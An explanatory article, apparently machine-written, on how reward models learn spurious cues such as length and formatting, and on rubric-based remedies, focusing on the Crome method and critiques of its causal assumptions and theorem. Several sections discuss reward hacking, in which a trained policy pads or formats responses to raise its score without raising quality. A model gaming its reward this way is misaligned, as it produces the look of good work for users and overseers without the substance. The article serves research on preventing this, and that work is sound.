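# Reward models trained on rubrics of causally relevant criteria, and how well they resist spurious cues

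## Reward models, rubrics and spurious cues

A reward model is a machine-learning model that evaluates a language model's responses. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number rating the response's quality, though some reward models instead take two responses and pick the better one. Developers need reward models because training a chatbot requires evaluating far more responses than people could read. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a limited number of responses, a reward model learns to reproduce their choices, and its scores then guide the training of the language model, which is called the policy during training.

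Reward models are known to learn spurious cues, which are features that the better responses in their training data tend to share but that do not make them better, such as greater length or more bold text. A reward model that has learned these cues will give high scores to long, heavily formatted or flattering responses with little regard to their content. One proposed remedy is the rubric, an explicit list of what a good response to a given prompt must do. Rubrics are meant to make the score depend more on the properties that determine quality, known as causal attributes, and less on everything else.

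### How a reward model learns from pairs

The training data consist of pairs. A person, or sometimes a strong language model, reads two responses to one prompt and marks the better one. To turn these marks into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If the reward model gives response $A_1$ the score $s_1$ and response $A_2$ the score $s_2$, the probability that a judge prefers $A_1$ is

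$$P(A_1 \succ A_2) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}$$

With scores of 2 and 1, the gap is 1 and the probability that the judge chooses $A_1$ is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the gap matters. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising $-\ln P$ over all pairs. If the judge chose $A_1$, this pair adds a loss of 0.31. If the judge chose $A_2$, the loss is 1.31, and the next update lowers $A_1$'s score relative to $A_2$'s.

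A pairwise preference model reads the prompt and both responses together and outputs the probability that one response is better than the other, instead of scoring each separately. According to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026), some pairwise models estimate the score difference $s_1 - s_2$ directly. Such a model can compare two responses but cannot score a response on its own. Its preferences can also be cyclic (A over B, B over C, C over A), which is impossible when each response has its own score.

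### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) changes the policy by training it on pairs of responses, making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. A reward model can supply the preference labels. In one experiment in *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) sampled five responses per prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst as a training pair.

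In reinforcement learning the policy writes a response, receives its score and shifts towards whatever scored well. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used the common algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$R(x,y) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi^{\mathrm{RL}} \,\|\, \pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}\right)$$

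Here $R(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the trained policy has moved from the starting one, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

All of these methods search for high scores, but a response can score high either because it is good or because the reward model is wrong. Reward hacking is a rise in the score without a matching rise in quality. Zhang and colleagues point out that formatting is prone to this because a policy can add bullet points more easily than it can improve its content. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a typical case, in which the training score kept rising while a separate measure of quality peaked and then fell.

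### How a spurious cue gets in

Suppose a data set holds 100 pairs of answers, each with one accurate and one inaccurate answer. The accurate answer is always preferred, and in 80 of the pairs it is also longer. A rule that picks the longer answer is right on 80% of these pairs. On 100 new pairs in which the accurate answer is longer only 20 times, the same rule is right on 20%. A rule that picks the accurate answer is right on 100% of both sets. The change between the two sets is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on.

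A reward model that recognised accuracy perfectly would not need length. Real models recognise it imperfectly, but length is easy to measure, and training with the Bradley-Terry loss leads them to use any feature that helps predict the preferred answer. If a model uses only length, the best fit to the first data set gives the longer answer a lead of $\ln(80/20)$, about 1.39 points, which corresponds to an 80% chance of winning. Suppose the model also detects some evidence of accuracy, worth a lead of 1 point and unrelated to length. When the accurate answer is longer, the leads add up to 2.39 and the model gives it a 92% chance. When the accurate answer is shorter, the sum is $1 - 1.39 = -0.39$, its chance drops to 40%, and the model ranks the pair wrongly. Relying on length is still reasonable on the training data, because it helps predict the winner there and the loss does not distinguish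 spurious evidence from causally relevant evidence.

Real preference data favour longer responses less strongly than this, but the effect on reward models is still large. Singhal and colleagues examined three data sets: WebGPT (answers to open questions, with human labels), Stack (technical answers, ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues with machine-made labels). Always choosing the longer response was right on 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the pairs. Yet the trained reward models' scores correlated strongly with length, at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, across eight responses to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the models learned during training. Much of that learning seems to have come from a small set of easy pairs. The models never became confident either way on most pairs, and where they did, they mostly followed length, even when the longer response was the wrong choice.

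Policies trained with these reward models then learned to write longer responses. On WebGPT, PPO raised the average response from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments), and among responses of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. A policy trained instead with a formula that rewarded only length beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, against 58% for the policy trained with the real reward model; on RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were language models that may favour length themselves, a caveat noted in the paper, but the 2% figure does not depend on them.

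Balancing the data by length had mixed results. On WebGPT, the correlation with length vanished, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. On Stack, the reward model also lost accuracy, yet the policy trained with it wrote shorter answers and won 57% of comparisons against the standard policy. Length can also be a legitimate cue, because a longer answer may contain more information.

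Zhang and colleagues extended the study of bias from length to format. They took responses that contained a given pattern, such as bold text or a list, and removed only that pattern, making 200 pairs per pattern. An unbiased judge should choose each version about half the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model chose the bold version in 95.5% of cases and a pairwise preference model in 97%, so comparing both responses side by side did not prevent the bias. A small amount of data can create such a bias. A reward model trained on data with every list response removed chose lists 51% of the time. When the researchers added pairs in which the list version won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, the rate rose to 77.5%.

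### What newer reward models do

Developers have since curated their data with these findings in mind, and results now vary more between models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top model in a public ranking. For school mathematics problems, they prepared a concise correct answer, a wordy correct answer and an incorrect one. An older model still rewarded wordiness, but several newer ones penalized it, picking the incorrect answer more often when the correct one was wordy. Biases involving other cues were easier to find. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model ranked the right answer first, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The models then sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. When a correct answer opened with an expression of doubt, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

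Data from real users show a larger failure on length and format. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on 1,000 pairs from a public site where people vote on chatbot answers. In each pair, the voter had rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. The models agreed with the voters on 32.8% of the pairs on average (range 20.3% to 50.7%). These pairs are a real counterpart to the second data set in the example above, but a harsher test, since the rule "pick the longer answer" would score zero. The average probably overstates the fault somewhat, because selecting only votes against the longer answer also gathers careless votes, which a good reward model should not reproduce. But editing the final layer of each model to weaken its dependence on attributes such as length and formatting raised average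 agreement to 50.8%, so a good part of the shortfall did come from the cues.

Removing cues one at a time can also make a reward model rely more on the cues that remain, a problem that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examines. Spurious cues tend to occur together, so a model that can no longer rely on length may rely more on flattery or a confident tone. Zhang and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2024. After developers retrained their reward model to remove several other biases, it chose lists 84% of the time, up from 68.5%. Removing cues from a list therefore requires knowing every cue in advance.

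### Rubrics, and two ways of using them

A rubric approaches the problem from the other end, by listing what should count. Each item on it is a criterion. For the prompt "Why don't antibiotics cure a cold?" a rubric might read:

- states that viruses cause colds (3 points)
- states that antibiotics act on bacteria and not on viruses (3 points)
- mentions that needless use breeds resistant bacteria (2 points)
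- does not suggest taking antibiotics just in case (2 points)

A two-sentence answer that meets the first, second and fourth criteria gets 8 points out of 10. A full page with neat headings that names viruses as the cause, warns of resistance and then recommends finishing an old packet to be safe gets 5. The headings and the extra length earn nothing. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the general form as a weighted sum,

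$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $s(c_k, x, y)$ is the grade of response $y$ on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion.

A rubric-trained reward model does not need a rubric when it scores a response, although the formula requires one. Srivastava and colleagues trained one such model, Crome, using rubrics only to make the training data. A language model, called the oracle model, names the criteria for each prompt and rewrites responses along them, and the rewrites become training pairs. Once trained, Crome sees a prompt and a response (or two responses, in its pairwise version) but no rubric.

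A rubric-conditioned reward model receives the rubric as part of its input each time it scores a response. OpenRubrics and Rubric-ARM, two systems in Shan and Shao's survey, work this way, as does *CDRRM* (2026), which derives its criteria by contrasting responses with one another. Rubrics as Rewards has a general language model, rather than a specially trained scorer, grade responses against the rubric, and uses the grades in reinforcement learning. RLCF resembles Crome in using checklists to produce preference pairs, but it uses those pairs to train the policy through DPO, and the judge that labels them still reads the checklist.

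To resist spurious cues, a rubric-trained model must have learnt from the rewritten pairs what counts as quality, and must apply this to prompts for which nobody has written a rubric. Scoring takes no more compute than with an ordinary reward model, but a user cannot see which criteria produced a score, and correcting a badly chosen criterion means training again. With a rubric-conditioned model, a developer can read the criteria and change them without retraining, but the model's resistance to spurious cues is limited by the quality of the rubric and how well the model interprets it.

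Rubrics can reintroduce spurious cues such as length. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, across 12,956 criteria written for 500 prompts, those that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that reward it for leaving something out carried 8.6%. A policy can collect points under such rubrics by adding material, and *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that longer responses to the same prompt tend to satisfy more of the "contains" criteria. Length then earns reward even though no criterion mentions it. Rubrics can also fail to reward honesty. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests machine-written rubrics on questions that the available evidence cannot settle, and a rubric in that study gave an unsupported inference more credit than a response that kept to the evidence.

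A low score on a robustness test therefore has different possible causes in rubric-trained and rubric-conditioned models. In a rubric-trained model, the problem is either the training pairs or what the model learned from them. A rubric-conditioned model may have applied a poor rubric correctly or a good one incorrectly, and a tester can tell which only by changing the rubric and scoring the same responses again.

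## Deciding which features of a response cause its quality

To train a reward model on causal attributes, someone must decide which attributes are causal. Srivastava and colleagues base Crome on a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first helps determine the second. The graph shows when a reward model should ignore a feature such as length. Its assumptions are reasonable for many prompts, but they fail for some prompts and some raters.

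### Crome's causal graph

The graph starts with a query $Q$, which is the prompt, and an answer $A$. The answer has causal attributes $C(A)$, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious attributes $SP(A)$, such as length and formatting. The true reward $R^*$ is the score the answer deserves. $Q$ and $C(A)$ have arrows to $R^*$, but $SP(A)$ does not. Srivastava and colleagues assume the spurious attributes are far more numerous than the causal ones, and mostly unknown.

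Spurious attributes can still correlate with the reward, because the people or models that write better answers may share habits that don't affect quality. Knowledgeable writers, for example, may tend to be wordy.

The main assumption is that the true reward is a function of the prompt and the causal attributes alone:

$$R^*(Q,A) = f^*(Q, C(A)), \qquad \text{so} \qquad R^* \perp SP(A) \mid Q, C(A)$$

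The expression on the right means that $R^*$ is independent of $SP(A)$ once $Q$ and $C(A)$ are known. Suppose two answers to the question about antibiotics and colds make the same correct points equally clearly, one in 60 words and the other in 200. Under this assumption, they deserve the same score. Across a data set, longer answers may still deserve higher scores on average.

Srivastava and colleagues also assume that $f^*$ would stay the same if a different person labelled the answers or a different model wrote them, while the correlations between spurious attributes and everything else might change. The earlier example of 100 pairs fits this assumption, because accuracy decided the winner in both data sets but its correlation with length reversed.

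If a reward model meets Crome's goal, its score for an answer depends only on $C(A)$. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) formalises this kind of requirement for machine-learning models in general, stating that the output should not change when an intervention changes only the irrelevant attribute. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies the same condition to reward models.

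High accuracy on ordinary test data is weak evidence that a reward model relies on the features that cause a response's quality. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) points out that a learned reward can do almost perfectly on held-out data by using features that are only correlated with those causes, because the same correlations hold in that data.

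### Interventions, counterfactuals and rewrites

An intervention sets an attribute to a chosen value, whereas an observation only records the value it happens to have. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, illustrate the difference with a data set in which very negative responses also contain more typos and sloppy formatting. Comparing a reward model's average scores for negative and positive responses would measure the effect of all these features together. To isolate the effect of sentiment, one would have to change the sentiment of each response and leave the rest alone. The average effect of such a change is

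$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\left[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\right]$$

where $X$ is the prompt, $R$ is the reward model's score, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of one response with and without the attribute. A data set normally contains only one of the two versions.

The missing version is a counterfactual, the response as it would have been if one attribute had been different. Srivastava and colleagues write it as $A_{(C_j \leftarrow c'_j)}(u)$, where $C_j$ is the attribute that changes, $c'_j$ is its new value, and $u$ stands for all the background factors that produced the original. They let the change affect anything that depends on $C_j$, so if adding an explanation takes 40 words, the counterfactual may be 40 words longer. Reber and colleagues instead require both versions to be identical except for the chosen attribute. Such a pair may not exist for some attributes, since it is hard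 to add an explanation without adding words.

Nobody has a record of $u$, so Crome's rewrites can only approximate the exact counterfactual. The oracle model is instructed to change as little as possible beyond the one attribute, but its own writing tendencies also affect the new text. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos when it rewrote a response, whatever attribute they had asked it to change. They also had responses rewritten to the opposite sentiment and then back. If only the sentiment had changed, the reward model's scores would have returned to their original distribution, but they did not.

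They correct for this by comparing the first rewrite with the second instead of with the original. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for positive sentiment and subtracts 0.5 for typos. Rewriting a negative response to be positive also removes its typos, so its score rises by 1.5. Rewriting it back to negative doesn't restore the typos, so the two rewrites differ by 1 point, which is the effect of sentiment alone.

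This works if the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if their effect on the score simply adds to the effects of the other attributes. Typo correction plausibly meets the first condition. Changes in length often will not, because a model will tend to lengthen an answer when asked to make it more complete and shorten it when asked to make it less complete.

Reber and colleagues note that asking for a "more helpful" response is different from asking for one that is "more helpful, providing additional relevant information", so the wording of the instruction partly defines the attribute. Their method measures what affects a reward model's score. Testing the reward model can't establish whether an attribute should affect the score, because that depends on $R^*$.

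### Features that matter for some prompts only

In one of Crome's worked examples, the prompt is "Can you provide a table showing two potential causes for global warming?" and the oracle model lists five weighted causal attributes: accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1). Yet Srivastava and colleagues name length and formatting as typical spurious attributes and use both as spurious criteria in a control experiment.

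The two classifications are compatible if causal status depends on the prompt. The graph allows for this because an arrow runs from $Q$ to $C(A)$, and the causal attributes are defined as those that determine quality relative to $Q$. Someone who asks for a table has made format part of the task. Conciseness is harder to justify as a cause, since the user did not ask for a short answer, but Crome still treats it as one here. Srivastava and colleagues include a shortened version of the rejected answer among the training examples they show, as an upgrade in conciseness. For this prompt, Crome's data therefore trains the reward model to take some account of length.

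The example also shows that criteria overlap. The oracle model lists "providing a table" as a way to increase completeness, even though format is a separate attribute. Turning the table into a paragraph would therefore lower both, even if the rewrite was meant to change only one.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, explain that a reward model has to take the prompt into account because the type of task can change which response is better. In their example, the best level of conciseness is higher for a summary than for creative writing, and the reward depends on the squared distance from that level. If the task only added the same number of points to every response, those points would cancel out when comparing two responses to the same prompt.

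Suppose conciseness runs from 0 to 10, the best level is 8 for a summary and 4 for a story, and a response loses points equal to the square of its distance from the best level. If two responses differ only in conciseness, the one at level 7 loses 1 point as a summary and 9 as a story, while the one at level 5 loses 9 as a summary and 1 as a story. The first should therefore win when the user wants a summary, and the second when the user wants a story. A reward model that ignored conciseness would score them equally in both cases, and one that always rewarded conciseness would prefer the worse story. Making a reward model ignore a feature is therefore safe only if the feature is irrelevant to every prompt the model will be used on.

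### Raters who value style for itself

The independence assumption is harder to defend when people like a style for its own sake. A reader may prefer headings because they make a page easier to scan or because they look professional. That reader would then give different rewards to two answers with the same facts and relevance, so $R^*$ would depend on formatting even with $Q$ and $C(A)$ fixed.

One response is to count formatting as causal whenever raters value it. The assumption then holds by definition, but a developer can't use it to decide which features to ignore until someone has found out what raters value. The other response is to define $R^*$ as the quality of the answer apart from such tastes. The raters' choices then contain systematic errors, which a model that predicts those choices perfectly will reproduce. Crome's diagram doesn't settle which definition applies, since it describes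 $R^*$ as either the human-labelled reward or the ground-truth reward.

The stability assumption does not distinguish causes of quality from biases that almost all labellers share. If almost everyone likes bold text, its link to the recorded reward will persist when one labeller replaces another, just as the link with accuracy does. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves a result with the same limitation. It considers several labellers who each rely on a different subset of features. In the paper's example, one labeller uses features 1 to 4 and another uses features 3 to 5, so they share features 3 and 4. The shared features can be recovered from the data if the responses and labellers vary enough and the rewards are linear in the features.

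The shared features are the causal ones only if every labeller uses all of the causal features and no spurious feature is common to all labellers. Ng and colleagues state that a spurious feature used by every labeller would be indistinguishable from a causal one. Adding labellers therefore helps only if their biases differ. A causal feature that even one labeller ignores would be missing from the shared set.

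Whether a reward model should count a universal liking for bold text depends on what the model is for, so the data cannot settle the question. Crome leaves this decision to the oracle model. The version of the paper published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, makes this clearer than the June 2025 version. It calls the causal graph "conceptual" and says the attributes used in practice are proxies generated by the oracle model.

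### The theorem in the June 2025 version

The June 2025 version included a theorem intended to show that changing one causal attribute at a time leads a learner to the true causes, even when the spurious attributes are numerous and unknown. The theorem concerns a simplified problem, with these assumptions:

- Every attribute has only two values, $+1$ and $-1$.
- The true reward is a weighted sum of causal attributes and products of two causal attributes, with most weights equal to zero.
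- The learned reward has the same form but may also include spurious attributes, alone or in products.
- No spurious attribute depends on a causal one.
- Each training pair consists of an answer and its ideal counterfactual, in which one randomly chosen causal attribute has flipped while the other causal attributes stay fixed.
- The learner knows the exact difference in true reward between the two answers.

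The learner then solves a sparse regression problem. Among all sets of weights that reproduce the reward differences exactly, it chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute values:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{b} \|b\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Fb = \Delta R^*$$

Each row of $F$ records how much every attribute and every product changes within one pair, and $\Delta R^*$ lists the reward differences. Because spurious attributes do not depend on causal ones, they are the same in both answers, so their entries in $F$ are zero. Giving them weight would increase the sum without improving the fit, so their learned weights are zero. Products of a causal and a spurious attribute do change, however. According to the proof, these can be told apart from the true causes because only one causal attribute flips in each pair, so the entries for different terms are seldom nonzero together.

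With $k$ causal attributes, $\ell$ spurious attributes and $m$ pairs, the theorem bounds the error in the weights, with high probability, by

$$\|\theta - \hat{\theta}\|_2 \le c\, \|\theta_{\text{rest}}\|_1 \left(\frac{4}{k} + \sqrt{\frac{8 \log(k+\ell)}{m}}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ contains the true weights left over after the largest ones have been set aside. The number of spurious attributes appears only inside the logarithm. With five causal attributes, going from 100 spurious attributes to 10,000 increases the square-root term by about 41%, which twice as many pairs would offset. If the true reward has few enough terms, nothing is left over and the error is zero.

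These guarantees are too loose to be useful at Crome's scale. The proof sets aside fewer than $k/80$ weights, and Crome's oracle model identifies five causal attributes, so none are set aside. With the proof's constant of $4\sqrt{2}$, the error bound is then more than 4.5 times the sum of the absolute true weights. A learner that set every weight to zero would have an error smaller than this bound.

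The proof also appears to have a gap for large $k$. It requires the average squared entry in each column of $F$ to be close to 1. But each causal attribute flips in only one pair out of $k$, and a flip changes it by 2, so the average is $4/k$. Rescaling the columns would fix this, but it would also increase the correlations between them by the same factor, and the proof relies on those correlations being small.

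Even if the proof were sound, the theorem would not fully describe how Crome is trained. Crome's reward model is a neural network that learns from labels marking which answer is better, without exact reward differences. It also trains on the original preference pairs, which contain the spurious correlations, whereas the regression uses only the counterfactual pairs. The regression gives zero weight to purely spurious terms because it is designed to keep weights small, and the pairs contain no evidence that those terms are irrelevant.

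The assumption that spurious attributes do not depend on causal ones conflicts with Srivastava and colleagues' own account of their training pairs. Their diagram of a rewrite includes a group of spurious attributes, $SP_2$, that change along with the causal attribute. They give the example of length, which can change when a rewrite changes clarity.

For example, suppose the true reward is completeness, with a weight of 1, and every rewrite that flips completeness from $-1$ to $+1$ also flips length from short to long. Each attribute changes by 2, and so does the true reward. A weight of 1 on completeness and 0 on length fits every pair, but so does 0.5 on each, and so does 0 on completeness and 1 on length. All three have the same sum of absolute weights, so nothing in the regression favors the correct one. More pairs of this kind would not help. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*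 makes the general point that a method designed for one causal structure need not work under another.

Srivastava and colleagues recognise that these attributes vary together and give this as a reason for adding irrelevant-query pairs to the training data. The theorem does not cover those pairs, so experiments are needed to test whether adding them solves the problem.

The ICLR version drops the theorem and its proof and uses their appendix for the global-warming example. It keeps only a short remark that the error grows linearly with the number of causal attributes in the worst case and is zero in the best, without stating the assumptions behind this. Its new diagram shows a two-way relationship between $C(A)$ and $SP(A)$, which the theorem would have ruled out. The ICLR version also lists formal guarantees of invariance to spurious attributes as future work, so the evidence for Crome comes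 from its test results.

### What preference data can identify

Other researchers have asked when causes can be recovered from preference data at all. A cause is identifiable if only one answer about its effect is compatible with unlimited data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat each prompt with its two responses as a treatment, in the medical sense, and the rater's choice as the outcome. They give three conditions that together are sufficient:

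- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the rater would make when shown that prompt and those responses.
- Unconfoundedness: which prompts and responses a rater sees is unrelated to what the rater prefers.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

Under these conditions, the observed choices determine the difference in reward between two responses. Positivity cannot hold for whole texts, because almost all possible responses will never appear in any data set. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace it with two conditions on features. A limited set of features, which may include length and style, must capture everything that affects the reward, and every combination of those features must have some chance of occurring. The second condition is often close to failing, because some combinations are rare. For example, complete answers tend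 to be long, so the data contain few short, complete answers.

Their experiment shows the harm this causes. They used UltraFeedback, a preference data set on which Crome was also trained, and defined an artificial reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following. They then varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data, and tested each reward model on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs with a negative correlation.

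| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

In the full data set the correlation is 0.63, close to the value in the third row. Both features were causes of the reward, so a reward model can give one genuine cause the credit that belongs to another, even without a spurious cue. No correlation was perfect, so the reward was identifiable in principle in every row, but the models had too few informative examples.

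Unconfoundedness fails when people judge responses to prompts they wrote themselves. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about specialised topics and also prefer detailed answers full of technical terms. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to reward technical terms in answers on those topics, whoever is asking. The example also casts doubt on Crome's stability assumption, because experts and other users may value the same attributes differently.

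Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated the problem with dialogues rated either for helpfulness or for harmlessness. When each type of prompt always came with one of the two objectives, every model they trained scored just under 55% on the opposite combinations. Accuracy rose as they mixed prompts and objectives. Models designed to separate the features of the text from the rater's objective were more accurate than the others, but only when the data contained some mixing.

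Ng and colleagues also prove a result for the easier case in which a known quantity, such as length, stands in for the spurious attribute. The features unrelated to that quantity are identifiable as a group if the text's underlying features can in principle be recovered from the text and the distribution of the spurious features changes enough with the quantity. But they define every feature that depends statistically on the quantity as spurious. If complete answers are usually longer, the method would discard completeness along with padding.

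Rewriting can supply the missing combinations. A language model can shorten a complete answer or make a short one more complete, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend such targeted interventions when collecting preference data. In a full experiment, people would then compare the original with the rewrite, and their choices would show whether the change mattered to them. Crome instead bases the label on the instruction, so if the oracle model is told to make an answer more accurate and the rewrite passes verification, the rewrite is labelled as better. The pairs therefore reflect the oracle model's judgement of what improves an answer, and they are evidence about the causes of human preference only to the extent that this judgement matches the raters'.

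## Writing the criteria for each prompt

The simplest rubric applies the same written principles to every prompt, as in Constitutional AI, which Shan and Shao class as a fixed-principle method. But format can matter for one prompt and be irrelevant to the next, as with the request for a table of causes, so many rubric methods use a separate list of criteria for each prompt. People can write that list, a language model can write it from the prompt, or a model can derive it by comparing a preferred response with a rejected one.

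### Three sources of criteria

Human-written criteria take the most labour. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected them for 1,147 pairs of responses. For each pair, two annotators independently drafted between two and ten yes/no questions, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts, keeping only criteria that both supported. A real requirement that only one annotator noticed would therefore be lost. The annotators saw only the prompt, which stopped them from building criteria around features of a particular answer. They also included requirements that the user had left unstated, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people. Using this procedure on Crome's roughly 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs would take 120,000 drafts and 60,000 reviews.

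Having a language model write the criteria from the prompt alone is far cheaper. But its list may omit a requirement the user left unstated, include one the user does not have, or change from one run to the next.

Deriving criteria by contrast, as OpenRubrics does, requires a labelled pair of answers. The resulting criteria separate real answers, whereas a list written from the prompt may contain only things that both answers already do. But any difference between the two answers can become a criterion, including a spurious cue. Suppose the preferred answer has a friendly opening sentence in 70 out of 100 pairs and the rejected answer has one in the other 30. If a model turns this difference into a criterion each time, 70 criteria will reward friendly openings and 30 will penalise them, which is the same correlation as in the preference data.

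The form of the criteria also matters. Shan and Shao note that yes/no checklists are easy to add up but coarse, while free-text critiques express more but are hard to convert into a score. Descriptions of several performance levels fall in between.

### Crome's two prompts

Crome combines the second and third approaches. Its oracle model first receives the question and both candidate answers, without being told which one won. It must name five "mutually exclusive" attributes for rating an answer, with importance scores that sum to 1. Under the instructions, the attributes should be independent of each other and depend largely on the question.

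A second prompt then takes one attribute at a time and asks for exactly five "causal elements", features of a response that directly raise or lower that attribute. This time the oracle sees the two answers labelled as accepted and rejected. The instructions tell it to use them only to understand the attribute in context, and to leave out "non-causal heuristics". The result is a list of 25 elements per question. For the request for a table showing two potential causes of global warming, it included these:

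| Attribute | Weight | Raises the attribute | Lowers the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.3 | describing correctly how greenhouse gases trap heat | including irrelevant or incorrect details |
| Completeness | 0.25 | giving examples of the effects of land-use change | omitting crucial explanations |
| Clarity | 0.2 | stating how each cause leads to warming | referring to a source the reader cannot see |
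| Format | 0.15 | using a table with column headers | none listed |
| Conciseness | 0.1 | omitting essential details or context | adding unnecessary opening or closing phrases |

The overlap between these attributes can lead to bad rewrites. In the oracle's lists, leaving out essential details lowers completeness, accuracy and clarity but raises conciseness. A rewriter that followed the conciseness list literally could delete a necessary explanation and make the "upgraded" response worse than the original.

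The weights do little to limit the damage, because neither the rewriting prompts nor the training loss includes them. A pair that differs in conciseness (weight 0.1) gets the same kind of label, and counts as much in training, as a pair that differs in accuracy (weight 0.3).

Crome's published verification prompts check the rewritten responses, although Srivastava and colleagues write that they review the list of attributes for coherence and consistency. A language model receives the question, the original response, the rewrite and the list of elements. It must answer "Pass" only if the chosen attribute has changed significantly and everything else has stayed the same. In the global-warming example, nine of the ten rewrites passed. The conciseness upgrade, which had also lost the table's header row, failed. The padded version of the chosen answer passed, so the reward model can still learn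 from this prompt to penalise padding.

None of these checks tests whether an attribute belongs on the list. If the oracle named "friendliness" as a criterion for a question about tax law, a rewrite that made the answer friendlier and changed nothing else would pass.

Writing the criteria costs little. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that 600,000 rewrites with Gemini 2.0 Flash cost about $120, at $0.40 per million output tokens. At that price, lists of 25 elements for 60,000 prompts would add roughly $36 in output, if each list takes about 1,500 tokens. Verification and input tokens would cost extra.

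### How a cue becomes a criterion

The global-warming example also shows the risk of letting the oracle see the answers. The chosen answer opens with "Sure, here is a table", while the rejected one starts directly with the table and ends by referring to a "Table 1" that does not exist.

The oracle included both differences in the elements. It listed references to unavailable sources as a fault under clarity, and their absence as a merit under format. The comparison helped here, because a reference to a missing table is a real defect that a model might not have identified from the prompt alone. But the oracle also listed a short introductory sentence as improving format. Elsewhere in their paper, Srivastava and colleagues describe polite openings such as "Sure, I can help you with that" as potentially spurious.

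The cue then appeared in a rewrite. When the oracle upgraded the format of the rejected answer, it added an opening sentence and removed the reference to the missing table. The rewrite passed verification, and its label would train the reward model to prefer it to the original. The rewrite is probably better overall, but training on this pair would credit the opening sentence with part of the improvement that came from removing the bad reference. Generating the criteria again with the answers hidden, and comparing the two lists, would show how often this happens.

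### What happens with deliberately bad criteria

Srivastava and colleagues tested whether the choice of criteria matters by replacing Crome's attributes with five that are often spurious: emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. They trained a reward model on pairs built along these attributes and tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks pairs of responses correctly in ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

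They report a significant degradation, but its size depends on how one reads their chart. The axis shows accuracy relative to an ordinary reward model trained only on the original preference data. The printed labels are +4.6 points on average, −0.7 for chat, +7.1 for difficult chat, +7.4 for safety and +4.6 for reasoning. These cannot be Crome's gains over the ordinary model, because the main results put its average gain at 6.6 points. The labels most likely show Crome's lead over the control, in which case the control still beat the ordinary model by about 2 points. If they instead show the control's gains over the ordinary model, bad criteria reduced the average gain by only 2 points.

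On either reading, a model trained with poor criteria did better than one trained without any added pairs. One possible reason is that the five attributes are not entirely spurious. A garbled answer is worse than a fluent one, and some users ask for a particular format or length.

The control also differs from Crome in two ways, since its attributes are doubtful and are the same for every prompt. A fairer comparison would add a fixed list of sensible attributes, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. The oracle's own output suggests that such a list might perform nearly as well as Crome. In ten examples that Srivastava and colleagues print, Gemini 2.0 Flash listed accuracy or correctness in seven and clarity in seven. The experiment therefore supports choosing relevant criteria over irrelevant ones, but it does not show how much is gained by writing them separately for each prompt.

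### Changing the oracle model

Another way to vary the criteria is to change the model that writes them. Srivastava and colleagues repeated their procedure with Gemma-3-27B-IT, a weaker model, in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also tested on reWordBench, which consists of RewardBench pairs edited in ways that should not change the ranking.

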